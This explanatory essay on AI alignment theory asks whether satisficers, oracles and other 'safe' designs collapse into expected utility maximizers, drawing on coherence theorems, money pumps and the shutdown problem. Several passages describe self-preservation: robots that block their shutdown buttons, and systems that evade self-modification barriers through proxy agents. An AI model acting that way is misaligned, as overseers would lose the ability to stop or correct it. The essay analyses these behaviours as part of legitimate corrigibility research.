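# Does every safe AI design turn into an expected utility maximizer?

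## What does it mean to say that a safe design is secretly a maximizer?

An expected utility maximizer is an agent that always picks the available option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Economists and mathematicians developed this model of rational choice from the 1940s onward, and AI researchers later adopted it as their standard picture of an ideal agent. Many people who work on AI safety think a powerful maximizer would be dangerous, so they have proposed designs that do useful work without maximizing, or that maximize something harmless. Critics have replied to each proposal that the design already is an unrestrained maximizer or will become one. Any argument for that reply is a collapse argument. The claims in these arguments differ a good deal, and a design can be vulnerable to one but not another.

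### Choosing by expected utility

An agent, in this theory, is anything that receives observations and selects actions. Its policy is the rule that assigns an action to each observation it might receive. Its utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher in the agent's preferences. Few actions have certain results, so the agent also needs probabilities. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all possible outcomes *o*, of the probability of *o* given *a* times the utility of *o*:

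EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

A delivery robot's utility might be the number of parcels it delivers in a day. On the motorway it delivers 10 parcels if the traffic flows, which has a probability of 0.8, and 2 if there is a jam, so the expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. On the back road it delivers 8 parcels for certain, so the expected utility is 8. A maximizer takes the motorway, and would do so even if the figures were 8.001 and 8, because it chooses the option with the higher expected utility however small the difference.

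That last feature accounts for much of the fear of unrestrained maximizing. *Mild optimization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, gives the standard illustration, an AI with the job of painting one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. The goal looks modest, but the AI can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, and it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success above one with 0.999. If every extra unit of energy raises the probability slightly, the best plan uses all the energy within reach. The AI would choose that plan because it is instructed to take the highest-scoring plan from a very long list, even though its utility function places no value on using energy.

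The other worry is that a maximizer would protect itself and acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) described a robot that values only winning games of chess. The robot can't win games once it is switched off, so actions that keep it running score higher than actions that let people unplug it. More computers and energy would help it win, so acquiring them also scores well, even by theft if that works. Nobody programmed either behaviour, and the same reasoning applies to almost any goal. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", which the abstract of his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) defines as tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted.

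### Six attempts at restraint

The proposals that later sections examine are attempts at counteracting them.

- A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold.
- A quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction *q* of a base distribution, which is a trusted distribution of actions such as a human's.
- A myopic agent has an objective that counts only the present step or episode.
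- An oracle only answers questions.
- An impact-penalized agent pursues its goal minus an impact measure, a penalty on how far its actions change the world or its own power to change it.
- An approval-directed agent takes the action that an overseer, judging the action itself, would rate highest.

A designer can change three parts of the maximizer's rule: the utility function, the set of available actions, and the instruction to take the highest-scoring action. Satisficers and quantilizers drop the instruction. For example, the delivery robot could take either road if it were a satisficer with a threshold of 7 parcels. Oracles have fewer available actions, since they can only answer questions. Myopic, impact-penalized and approval-directed agents, in their usual forms, still take the highest-scoring option and only change how options are scored. Pointing out that an approval-directed agent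 maximizes something is therefore not a criticism unless a problem follows from it.

### How the objection arose

The objection is older than several of these designs, and it began as a claim about all of them. Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) argues that self-improvement would push any system, whether it started as a neural network, an evolutionary algorithm or a theorem-prover, into the same small class of "rational economic" systems. Anything an agent does takes space, time, matter and usable energy. Omohundro calls a pattern of choice a vulnerability if it uses up these resources with no benefit by the agent's own standard. For example, an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles and end where it began. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to find and remove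 such faults, and a theorem from economics shows that an agent with none of them behaves as if it maximized expected utility.

In the 2008 lecture, Omohundro added the condition that a system has an incentive to remove its irrationalities if doing so doesn't take too many resources. The theorem is about behaving *as if* one maximized utility, but Omohundro drew the stronger conclusion that advanced systems would want to write down an explicit utility function and protect it. To connect the two, Omohundro argued in a November 2007 talk that adopting an explicit utility function takes few resources and rules out all circular preferences at once. However, none of the six designs is defined by a circular preference, so the example of the driver in California is not enough to extend the argument to a satisficer or an oracle.

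Stuart Armstrong (2011) made such an argument for one design in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a short LessWrong post. A satisficer that can rewrite its own code can easily reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are about as dangerous as maximizers, unless someone has programmed very good rules against doing this. Unlike Omohundro's systems, which change to repair a weakness, Armstrong's satisficer need not have one, because becoming a maximizer is just one way to reach its threshold.

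### Approving a successor

Two terms describe whether an agent's way of deciding would persist when, as in Armstrong's case, the agent can choose its own successor by editing itself or building another machine. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve of a successor that decides as it does, and reflectively stable if it would approve *only* of such successors. A satisficer is consistent, because another satisficer could well reach the threshold, but it is not stable, because a maximizer could reach the threshold too. By contrast, *Reflective stability*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with a large section on AI alignment, describes an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips and so builds only successors that care about paperclips. Stability means that a property will last, whether it is good or harmful.

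Some agents fail even the weaker test. Under causal decision theory, an agent weighs only what its act would cause. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has already rewarded or penalized the agent for the choice it is about to make. An agent that follows causal decision theory would rather follow a different theory in this case. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, cite the case as a failure of a strict condition on rationality, that a decision theory should not recommend its own replacement.

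An agent such as a satisficer may have no objection to a change and also no motive for it. In the same paper, Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" when an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. They sketch a proof for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once to maximize expected utility. The proof assumes that a policy's success depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on how it computes. Then for any policy that includes self-modification, another policy without it produces the same behaviour and has the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

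A maximizer can be indifferent only between policies that are equally good by its own measure, while a satisficer is indifferent across a much wider range. With a threshold of 7 parcels, a satisficer treats a plan worth 7 and a plan worth 7,000 as equally acceptable, and the second may well involve a maximizer. So a satisficer can end up maximizing without being drawn towards it. How often this would happen depends on how it picks among acceptable plans, which the definition doesn't specify.

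A maximizer's utility function is not always stable either. Omohundro listed three cases in which a maximizer would change it. In the most interesting, which he credited to Carl Shulman, an agent in a conflict changes its utility function to value revenge, even revenge that leaves it worse off, and shows the change to its opponent to deter an attack.

### The other-izer problem

If maximizing is dangerous and satisficing does not last, a designer would want another way of choosing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posed the search for one as an open problem. He wrote in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013) that, for an agent with limited computing power, maximization is impossible, satisficing is too weak, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's rule for when a program should replace itself with a new one is underspecified.

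Arbital's *Other-izing* gives the longer statement and goes through the known candidates. A real machine cannot work out the expected utility of every possible action, so maximizing is impractical whether or not it is safe. A satisficer is practical but can be wasteful. Suppose its threshold is 0.95 and it has found a plan worth 0.98. It could follow that plan with a probability of 97% and a worthless plan otherwise, because 0.97 × 0.98 is just above 0.95. Few people would want a powerful system to gamble like that for no reason. A third candidate, the meliorizer, keeps its current policy until it finds one with higher expected utility. It is reflectively consistent because it can approve of another meliorizer, but it will become a maximizer if doing so has higher expected utility than staying as it is.

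An "other-izer" would be a rule that improves on all three. It has to work for an agent with limited computing power, behave acceptably in an AI built for particular tasks, and be at least reflectively consistent, preferably reflectively stable. *Mild optimization* adds that designers should be able to set how hard the system tries, and that the setting should stay where they put it. That page, last edited in February 2025, still lists the problem as open.

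Stability is a demanding requirement, and it is fair to ask which systems need it. A system that cannot alter itself or build anything has no successor to approve. The usual answer is that successors can be small. According to *Mild optimization*, a reasoning process contains many steps at which taking the top-ranked solution is as easy as taking a random good one, and hard optimization can enter at any of them without any dramatic rewriting. The page makes an exception for a system that runs only fixed, known steps and sets up nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. That exception covers little general-purpose AI but a good deal of ordinary software.

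### Five claims in one sentence

"This design is secretly a maximizer" can mean at least five things, and the delivery robot can illustrate all of them. Suppose the robot is now a satisficer with a threshold of 7 parcels, and it took the back road this morning.

Someone may mean that an observer can describe the robot's behaviour as maximizing some utility function. Such a re-description is always possible. If the robot takes the back road this morning, its behaviour maximizes a function that assigns 1 to that history and 0 to every other. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that any history of behaviour fits a utility function that ranks that history above all others. This includes the behaviour of a van that stays in its parking space. Re-description bears on safety only if it produces a utility function that the critic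 can state in advance and that predicts what the design will do next.

A different claim is that the design's own rule already maximizes some other quantity. Checking this requires looking at the specification, because two robots with the same label can follow different rules. One team might have its robot choose the plan with the highest probability of delivering at least 7 parcels. That robot maximizes a probability and has the same problem as the AI with the pink car. Another team might have its robot look through plans in random order and take the first with an expected utility of 7 or more. No step in that procedure maximizes anything. A critic who makes this claim has to name the quantity and point to the step that maximizes it.

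Omohundro's claim that others exploit non-maximizers until they change is a prediction about losses, and it depends on three conditions: the design's choices must leave it worse off by its own standard, some adversary or ordinary run of events must actually inflict the loss, and full maximization must be the natural remedy, when a local repair might be easier. It is unclear whether the robot meets even the first condition. It gave up 0.4 of a parcel in expectation by taking the back road, but both roads were good enough, so whether it lost anything depends on whether its standard is the threshold or the parcel count. How far such pressure reaches is still disputed. Rohin Shah has argued that the theorems behind it do not imply goal-directed behaviour, and Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, took the other side.

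Self-replacement is the claim that the design would rewrite itself as a maximizer or build one. To establish it, a critic must show that the design could do this, that its rule would select this option and not merely allow it, and that the new maximizer would lack the original design's restraint. Blocking the design's access to its source code may not prevent this. Omohundro imagined a system whose designers had given it a revulsion against changing its own code, and suggested that it might build proxy agents to run the forbidden computations, or add a new layer of software on top of the old and make its changes there. But that system puts all its effort into getting around every barrier, as a determined maximizer would, and the dispute is about whether a mild design would do the same.

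Finally, the claim may be that selection from outside the agent, through training or competition, will favour maximizers over the safe design. A company that runs a hundred delivery robots and keeps the ones with the best totals will end up with robots that take the motorway, whatever any single robot would have chosen. The critic has to show that maximizers do better on whatever the process measures, in situations that arise, and that the process has maximizers to choose from. Omohundro was careful to limit the claim to situations that arise. His Singularity Summit talk describes a male bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper for hours, every day for a month. The bird's ancestors had never encountered bumpers, so evolution had never removed the fault. Selection can likewise produce an agent that maximizes in familiar conditions and does something else outside them.

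Within a few minutes, Omohundro's lecture moves from claims about exploitation to claims about markets and evolution, and then to claims about self-modification. Support for one claim does not carry over to the next, even though hearing them so close together can make them sound like a single argument. The fact that every behaviour fits some utility function gives no reason to expect any robot to rewrite itself. Some of the claims even conflict, because if a satisficer is already a maximizer in the sense that matters, it cannot later turn into one.

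### Two questions for every design

What exactly does the design maximize, and over which options? And does that bring back the danger that its designers meant to remove?

The words about options are needed for cases like chess. An ordinary chess program rates the legal moves and plays the one with the highest rating. It maximizes without restraint, but it is harmless because every option it considers is a move on a board. Omohundro's robot pursues the same goal by the same rule, but its options include copying itself to other machines and stopping anyone who tries to unplug it, and it takes into account every game it might win in the future.

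The second question is separate because a design can be dangerous without maximizing anything. For example, the robot that stops at the first acceptable plan is not maximizing, but if one of the plans on its list delivers 7 parcels by driving through a crowd, it may stop at that one.

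## Does all behaviour maximize some utility function?

All behaviour maximizes some utility function if the function can be about anything at all. The re-description version of the collapse argument relies on a short, correct proof of this. But we learn very little about a design from this proof until someone specifies which things the utility function may rank.

### A utility function for any policy

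A deterministic policy prescribes exactly one action in every situation. Let a history *h* be the complete sequence of an agent's observations and actions, and define a utility function over histories:

U(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one the policy prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows the policy produces a history with utility 1 whatever it observes, so its expected utility is 1. No history has a utility above 1, so the policy maximizes expected utility. Any policy that might depart from the prescribed actions has a lower expected utility.

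The usual example is a robot that only twitches. If it runs for three steps and can twitch or stay still at each one, there are eight possible histories. A utility function can assign 1 to the history with three twitches and 0 to the other seven. The robot that always twitches then has an expected utility of 1. A faulty copy that misses each twitch with probability 0.1 has an expected utility of 0.9³, or about 0.73.

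The robot maximizes the function without trying to twitch as much as possible, because the function requires *every* action to be right. A single missed twitch makes the whole history worthless, but if someone unplugs the robot after two correct twitches, it has lost nothing. If the function instead awarded a point per twitch, a maximizer would have a reason to stop twitching for a moment and disable its off switch, because it could then twitch for much longer.

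A policy that picks actions at random needs a looser function, which gives 1 to any history made up of actions the policy *might* take. The policy is then optimal, but so is every other policy that chooses among the same actions, whatever the probabilities. The loosest function gives every history the same value, so every policy is optimal. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that describing something as a maximizer of a constant function makes no false predictions, but only because it makes no substantial ones.

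### Shah's conclusion and Fernandez's reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the twitching robot to criticize a common argument that a very capable AI will look like an expected utility maximizer and will therefore be dangerous. All behaviour maximizes some utility function, even twitching, which isn't aimed at any goal. So a system can maximize some utility function without pursuing goals. Grace points out that since not all behaviour is dangerous, a description that fits all behaviour can't be what makes an AI dangerous. Shah wanted people to base their arguments about risk on goal-directedness, meaning behaviour that looks aimed at some result, and to give separate reasons for expecting it.

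In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepted the logic but thought that it missed a connection. Any system can be modelled as a maximizer, but he proposed that the goal-directed systems are those for which this is the *best* model. "Best" could mean needing the least computation. Someone who wants to predict a chess program's next move could work through its source code by hand, but would usually do better to ask which move wins. "Best" could also mean shortest. A program can predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that treats the robot as a maximizer would have to model the world and search for the action that best brings about whatever the robot brings about, so it would be much longer and no more accurate.

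Fernandez also expected most systems that are best modelled as maximizers to seek computing power and protect themselves. Shah answered that the "best model" test would also flag harmless systems. For many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This objection works against the version of the test that depends on the observer's abilities, but it is weaker against the version about the shortest program, where the choice of programming language changes the comparison by at most a fixed amount. A commenter objected that finding out whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a maximizer requires working out how it would behave, and anyone who can do that could check directly whether it would deceive people.

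### What happens inside

Grace made two objections to Shah's argument. One is that Shah considers what coherence logically implies, when the question is what it makes likely. Coherence, meaning preferences that fit together as expected utility theory requires, may not rule out any behaviour, but it can still make some behaviour more likely. AI systems that have anything like preferences will probably start out with ordinary ones, about money, points or clicks. If they become more coherent, they will probably end up with a more consistent version of those preferences rather than a preference for one exact sequence of twitches.

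The other objection is that coherence depends on what goes on inside an agent as well as on what it does. Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit and talk. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. An observer could describe both couples as maximizing the time they spend parked, but couldn't tell from that description that the second couple will probably settle the argument and drive off. Similarly, a twitching creature might have preferences that its twitching fails to satisfy, and it might change if it noticed.

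The strength of such a pressure towards coherence is a separate question. But Grace's example also counts against the argument that a safe design is *already* a maximizer because some utility function fits its behaviour. Such a fit doesn't show that the system is coherent, let alone that anything in it computes or compares utilities.

### Which things the function may rank

Expected utility theory does rule out some patterns of choice once the outcomes are fixed, such as the circular preferences of Omohundro's driver. In a version from AI Impacts, someone prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. A utility function over the three fruits would need

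U(apple) > U(pear) > U(quince) > U(apple)

and no numbers satisfy that. The only way out is to change what counts as an outcome. If "an apple when the alternative was a pear" is a different outcome from "an apple when the alternative was a quince", the circle disappears. A function over whole histories always makes this move available, because no two occasions are ever exactly alike.

The post *a simple toy coherence theorem*, from August 2024, proves a more general result for a simple world. The agent always knows the current state of the world, its action completely determines the next state, and only the final state has any value. Suppose a van could drive between any two parking spaces but always stays where it is. If this policy is optimal, space A must be worth at least as much as space B, because the van stays in A when it could move to B. B must also be worth at least as much as A,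 because the van stays in B when it could move to A. The same is true of every pair of spaces, so the policy is optimal only if all final positions have equal value, in which case every policy is optimal. If the utility function can also reward the steps along the way, it can reward the van for not moving, which makes staying put optimal.

The theorem uses the van's full policy, including what it would have done from spaces where it never parked. If an observer had seen only one van in one space, a function that favours that space would have fitted perfectly. Some of Shah's critics pointed out that calling a system a maximizer is more informative once we know how it would behave in situations that didn't arise. Shah agreed, but replied that the argument he was criticizing used no such knowledge and assumed only that the AI was intelligent.

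The satisficing delivery robot, which takes the first plan it finds that is worth at least 7 parcels, shows what this means for a safe design. Between a certain 8 parcels and a certain 10, it sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, so a utility function of the number of parcels must give 8 and 10 the same value. It also sometimes takes the back road and sometimes the motorway, which requires

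U(8) = 0.8 × U(10) + 0.2 × U(2)

and since U(8) equals U(10), U(2) must equal them as well. Yet the robot never accepts a certain 2 parcels when it could have 8, and a function that values 2 and 8 equally can't explain why. So this satisficer does not maximize the expected value of any function of the parcel count, except in the empty sense that a constant function allows everything. A function over its whole history would still fit.

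Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, distinguishes preferences about the future state of the world, such as all the parcels being at their addresses by evening, from preferences about how things are done, such as never driving on the pavement. An agent that only has preferences about the future treats its own actions only as means, so it will tend to have the drives that Omohundro described. An agent that also cares how it acts may resist those drives without making a mistake by its own standard. Byrnes gives the example of a play stock market in a school where the pupils don't care about the pretend money and only want the prices to show funny numbers. They will pass up obvious profits, and someone who assumes that they want money will call them irrational.

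Byrnes therefore thinks that an argument that a capable AI will be dangerous must give a reason to think the AI cares about future outcomes, and then show that a competent agent of that kind is dangerous. Theorems about expected utility help only with the second part. Byrnes strongly expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, partly because developers train them on results, but he accepts that he could be wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer to Shah also appeals to training. He argues that a process that grades later outcomes would eliminate agents that go round in circles, even if some strange utility function fits them. That may well be true, but it is a claim about which agents training selects, not a consequence of the theorems.

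### Measuring when the description is informative

Several researchers have tried to turn "best modelled as a maximizer" into something one can calculate. Most of them start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. A "device" explanation is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" explanation is a goal together with the assumption that the system mostly takes the best actions for reaching it. Both start with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then gives

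P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

"Agents and Devices" tests this calculation on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the calculation favoured "device" with near certainty. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 in favour of "agent". A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, instead of the 36 it needed, was still classed as an agent because that balloon was so hard to reach by accident.

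The trivial utility function does not affect these results because the list of goals contained only the four balloons. The verdict depends on that list and on which rules for the device the observer considers simple. Dennett's thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and argues that whether a thermostat has agency at all depends on the frame of reference one chooses.

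*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between two categories with a score. The score is how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, with some level of skill, than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and the average log-probability of this prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two directions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

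MacDermott and colleagues note that the trivial construction limits their measure of goal-directedness. Every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the utility function can be about the policy's own actions, so the twitching robot would count as perfectly goal-directed towards its own twitches. To avoid this, they propose scoring a system only against things other than its actions, such as where it ends up, and they mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative.

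The utility function that best predicts an agent's behaviour may not be the one its designer had in mind. One experiment widened an agent's goal from one square of a grid to as many as four. The agent's policy was optimal for the wider goal, but a utility function that rewarded only the nearest goal squares predicted the policy better.

Jørgensen and colleagues set a minimum condition for a "non-trivial" agent, which must respond rationally to its utility function and behave differently in at least two settings of the rest of the system. This excludes a robot that twitches whatever happens. It still allows some empty descriptions, because a system that changed its behaviour for no reason would pass with a constant utility function.

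None of these tests finds a unique goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which works only from outward behaviour, notes that the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on such problems, treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as yet to be found.

Some researchers have therefore started to look inside the system as well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B on walking to a goal square on a grid. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and the walls denser, but behaviour alone could not show whether the model lacked the ability or the goal. In another test, the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up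 the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Those detours would count as optimal under a utility function fitted to all the model's moves.

Arghal and colleagues then trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. They used the probes to recover a rough map of the grid, with approximate positions for the model and the goal, and found that the model's moves were broadly consistent with the map.

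## Are agents that do not maximize expected utility exploited until they do?

People who make the exploitation argument predict that a design's behaviour will change, not just how we describe it. They expect an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility to keep losing things it values, and a capable agent to alter itself until the losses stop. Their argument combines a theorem from the 1940s with a story about trades, but the two fit together less neatly than many people assumed.

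### Four conditions on preferences

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which agents act as if they maximized expected utility. Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with given probabilities. There is a utility function that fits an agent's preferences, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, if and only if the preferences meet four conditions, or axioms:

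- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up a certain Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of X is high enough, and will keep Y when that chance is low enough.
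- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same is true of any other percentage above zero.

These conditions let us assign utilities to the delivery robot's outcomes. Suppose the best outcome is 10 parcels, with a utility of 1, and the worst is 2 parcels, with a utility of 0. By continuity, the robot likes some gamble between 10 and 2 parcels as much as getting 8 for certain. If that gamble has a 0.9 chance of 10, then 8 parcels have a utility of 0.9. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, so every lottery reduces to a chance of 10 parcels and otherwise 2, and the robot prefers the lottery with the higher chance of 10. This robot would take the back road, because the motorway offers only a 0.8 chance of 10 parcels.

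The theorem describes agents that meet its conditions. It gives no reason for an agent to meet them, and it does not involve trade or loss.

### A cent at a time

Money pumps are supposed to show how agents that do not maximize expected utility can be exploited. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's example, a person prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The person has a slice of mushroom pizza and pays one cent to swap it for pineapple. The seller then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and the onion for mushroom, both for free. The person accepts both swaps and ends up with the original slice and one cent less. If the seller charges a cent for every swap, a hundred rounds cost the person three dollars.

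The person has followed a dominated strategy, which means that another available strategy (here, keeping the first slice and the money) was better in some respect the person cares about and worse in none. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* generalizes from such cases to the claim that if no consistent ordering of preferences fits an agent's behaviour, the agent must be following a dominated strategy. Omohundro had made the same kind of argument using the driver who goes round in circles. Both then reasoned that a very capable AI would not keep accepting such avoidable losses, so its preferences would satisfy the axioms and it would behave as an expected utility maximizer.

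Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, splits this argument into three premises: there is a money pump against violations of each axiom, advanced AI will avoid money pumps, and it is informative to learn that an AI maximizes expected utility. Bales rejects all three. The third fails because any behaviour fits some utility function, as the previous section explained, but rejecting the other two takes more argument.

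### The missing theorem

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the results cited as "coherence theorems" proves that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Dominated strategies don't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem or in Leonard Savage's theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they concern an agent's degrees of belief and don't constrain its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it shows that the undominated policies are those that maximize expected utility for some set of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and completeness is part of what needs to be proved. Thornley found the same omission in Omohundro's version, since a person whose preferences contain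 no cycles won't drive in circles but may still be unable to rank some pairs of cities.

The AI argument needs a theorem showing that agents that avoid losses must maximize expected utility, and Thornley couldn't find one. Some readers thought the dispute was about the word "coherence", since the existing theorems are real and describe agents that are coherent in some sense, but that isn't enough for the AI argument.

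*Let's look for coherence theorems* states the claim precisely and gives a counterexample. A player can refuse to play or pick any whole number. The player loses if the number matches a hidden one and wins otherwise. Refusing is not dominated, because whichever number the player picks might be the hidden one. But refusing doesn't maximize expected utility. There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so some numbers must be extremely unlikely to be the hidden one. Even if losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, picking a sufficiently unlikely number is better than refusing. A commenter replied that someone who turns down every bet, however good the odds, still seems to be doing something wrong. That may be so, but it doesn't show that refusing is dominated.

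The player who always refuses violates continuity, since no chance of winning is high enough to justify the risk. Bales found no money pump in the literature for this axiom. The closest example is an agent that will pay one cent to avoid a 10%, 0.1% or 0.0001% risk of some disaster. These choices look odd, but the agent gets a lower risk of disaster for its cent, so nobody has led it into a certain loss.

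### Options an agent can't compare

According to Thornley, an agent that has to choose between two options and prefers neither isn't necessarily indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two ten-dollar notes will prefer either one if it comes with an extra dollar. But someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this second way of lacking a preference a preferential gap. Completeness rules out such gaps, so it is a stronger requirement than it first seems.

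The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against such gaps, and Johan Gustafsson developed it in a 2022 book on money pumps. Suppose the agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but can't compare the album with either. It starts with the egg and the dollar. Someone offers the album in exchange for both, and since the agent doesn't prefer what it has to the album, it may accept. Then someone offers the egg alone for the album, and it may accept again. It now has the egg without the dollar, although it could have kept both.

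The pizza eater preferred each swap, but the owner of the egg had no preference either way and could have refused at either step. So Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A-plus for B, the agent refuses A, because A is worse than A-plus. It keeps the album and has lost nothing by its own standard.

This rule does not fill the gap, because the same agent could still have accepted or refused the album if it had started with A and never turned down A-plus. The rule also does not force the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it plans ahead. Such an agent would never move to a position where every option was worse than something it had just given up.

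Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity and independence assume completeness, so if the rule works, they also fail against an agent with incomplete preferences. Gustafsson was asking what rationality requires, and philosophers disagree about that too. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rational preferences need not be complete. Bales suspects that the pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, but doesn't argue the point in detail.

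### What the gaps are for

Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to solve the shutdown problem. This is the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise does its job well. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains Thornley's theorem about why this is hard. Suppose that the delivery robot maximizes the expected number of parcels. It expects to deliver 10 parcels if it keeps running and 2 if someone presses the button. The chance of a press is 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it blocks the button and 0.9 if it presses the button itself. Its expected totals are then:

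- leaving the button alone: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6
- blocking the button: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2
- pressing the button: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8

An agent with complete preferences blocks its shutdown button if it values running more than being shut down, and presses the button if it values being shut down more. It leaves the button alone only if it values the two outcomes exactly equally, and then one extra parcel in either outcome is enough to make it block or press the button.

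A preferential gap is less fragile. Thornley proposes that agents have preferences only between histories of the same length. If the robot will run until noon, it prefers 6 parcels to 5, and if it will run until evening, it prefers 12 to 11. But it has no preference between 6 parcels by noon and 12, or even 13, by evening, so it has no reason to spend anything on changing when it shuts down.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained small agents to behave like this. According to Thorstad, the agents collect coins on a grid and can lengthen the game by stepping on a button. Training rewards them for varying the length of the game and for collecting as many coins as they can within whatever length they get. They learned to do both almost perfectly. But Thorstad points out that the number of coins such agents miss can grow without limit. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers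 100. An ordinary agent lengthens the game and gets 100, while an agent that picks either length with equal probability averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness by comparing an agent only with the best performance for the same length of game, and they accept that this differs from counting total coins. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because they are trying not to build the sort of agent that always chooses the longer game.

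Thorstad also doubts that the gaps are necessary. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button itself, only about the results. An agent that cares about what people want might object to disobeying them, or might take a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would be harmful. That agent could have complete preferences and still shut down when asked, but only if its designers had managed to make it care about the right things.

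Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, place the incompleteness in the preferences of the person the AI is meant to help. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better. Someone who can't compare the answers but has to pick one may pick differently on another day, and an AI that assumes complete preferences will mistake this for irrationality. In their model, an AI that is overconfident about what people want and treats them as irrational has less reason to let them overrule it. They conclude that the AI must be able to represent both its own uncertainty and the incompleteness of the person's preferences.

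For shutdown itself, Benavoli and colleagues drop continuity instead. Their AI compares options first by whether they obey the instruction to shut down, and considers the task only to break ties, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobeying. This gets around Thornley's theorem without gaps in the AI's own preferences, but it brings back the problem of the AI with the pink car, because such an AI would sacrifice any amount of useful work to make obeying slightly more probable.

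### A contract with oneself

John Wentworth and David Lorell think that agents will close their own gaps. In *Why Not Subagents?* they imagine choosing a pizza together when each of them can veto any change. These are the utilities they give to three of the toppings:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

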